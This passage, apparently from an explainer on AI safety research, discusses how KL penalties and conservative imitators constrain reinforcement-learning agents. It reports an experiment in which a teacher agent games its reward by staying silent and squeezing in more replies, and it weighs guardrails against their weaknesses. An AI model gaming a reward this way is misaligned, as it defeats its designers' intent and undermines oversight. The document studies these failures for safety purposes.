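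Mixtral was also the teacher's base policy. Industry practice was to apply a fixed penalty per token, but the researchers found this hard to tune. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent learned nothing. The researchers therefore built the agent so that its total divergence per conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 nats and four with a limit of 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it had learned to get much less reward than the others.

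With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of its divergence from the base model came in the first few replies, because after several silences, more silence is likely under the base model too. With 10 nats, the agent could not stay completely silent, but it used almost its whole budget to move towards silence.

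GPT-3.5 Turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 85% | Base model, 71% |
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 89% | Base model, 96% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82% | 10-nat agent, 86% |

A budget of 10 nats of divergence from the base model lets an agent always do something that the base model does about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to a student who is trying to talk. If they are right, the agent was further from human teachers than from the base model. A small divergence from the base model is therefore weak evidence that a language model still behaves like a person after reinforcement learning.

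The researchers also retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same limits on total divergence, which halved the divergence allowed per token. Silence did not become rarer under the 10-nat limit, and it became more common under the 20-nat limit. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over a conversation, since an agent can diverge once and change everything that follows.

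The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent pushing an imitator into silence, a simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show. But it does not show that high-reward plans are generally simple, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. The task was also small, and the teacher's rudeness was much less serious than a catastrophe.

In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, one reader questioned whether imitation generalises less well than reward, since an agent that can work out what would earn reward in a new situation can perhaps work out normal behaviour equally well. Another reader replied that reward does generalise further, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps towards it themselves. That supports the paper's concern, because an agent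 free to take such steps towards a cure could also take harmful ones.

A third comment compared the silent teacher to the slightly altered images that fool image classifiers, and suggested penalising conversations whose summaries look abnormal, as well as penalising abnormality token by token. A summary might well have revealed the silence. The suggestion is untested, and the model that judges the summaries would have to distinguish normal from abnormal conversations in new situations.

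### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the imitator used as the base policy with the conservative imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any sufficiently plausible model of the demonstrator.

In the valve example, the imitator's probability of 0.01 might come from two models. In one, with a posterior of 0.99, the demonstrator never opens the valve. In the other, with a posterior of 0.01, the demonstrator always opens it. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the two models' predictions, weighted by their posteriors, so a budget of 4.6 nats is enough for the agent to open the valve. The conservative imitator takes the minimum, which is 0 if both models count as plausible, so no finite budget is enough.

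The guarantee follows in one step. As long as the true model of the demonstrator stays among the plausible ones, which a low enough threshold makes very likely, the conservative imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Dividing by a smaller number makes the ratio in the KL formula larger, so

KL(agent‖conservative imitator) ≥ KL(agent‖demonstrator)

An agent that stays within *b* nats of the conservative imitator is therefore also within *b* nats of the demonstrator, even though the designers never had the demonstrator's policy.

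Cohen and colleagues sum up the usual method as "Don't do anything I wouldn't do", which allows an action unless the imitator is certain that the demonstrator would never take it. They sum up their own as "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which allows an action only if the demonstrator could take it under every plausible model. Their rule is close to the check in Kosoy's delegative agent, and it has the same effect as the copying rule wherever the demonstrator's behaviour in other states doesn't settle what the demonstrator would do. In a new situation the plausible models disagree, so little probability remains for any action and the agent has to ask. Unlike the copying rule, the KL budget also limits how far the agent may raise the probability of actions that the demonstrator rarely takes.

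The protection has drawbacks. In the extreme case, the conservative imitator gives every action a probability of 0, so designers must let the agent decline to act, and preferably have a demonstrator ready to take over. Cohen and colleagues expect requests for help to become rare, but the theorem they cite is about the imitator acting by itself. An agent that seeks reward may steer into different situations, where it could need help more often.

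The method also limits how far the agent can surpass people. Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow "decently-superhuman" performance but no more. If even one plausible model predicts that the demonstrator would never follow a plan, the agent can't follow it either, whether the plan is brilliant or disastrous.

The conservative imitator is still impractical for realistic tasks, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the proposal on a language model. Training several models and giving each action the lowest probability any of them assigns it might approximate the imitator. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless a strong argument shows that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. Hubinger's doubt about relying on agreement between similarly trained networks applies here too.

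Other researchers have applied pessimism to different parts of the system. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model, the program that predicts how people would rate an answer, to give low estimates. Language models trained with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty, but those trained with the pessimistic one did better without it. An agent has less reason to seek out strange behaviour if the reward model predicts a low reward for it. But the result is about how well the models performed, and it guarantees nothing in situations where the reward model still overestimates.

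*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes a guardrail that checks each action before an agent takes it. The guardrail blocks the action if, under any plausible interpretation of a safety rule, the probability of a violation is above a set threshold. The conservative imitator also uses the worst case, but over what the demonstrator might do rather than what a rule might mean. The guardrail could allow a safe plan that no person would have thought of. To block a harmful plan, it must include the intended meaning of the rule among its interpretations and predict the consequences of an action that nobody has tried.
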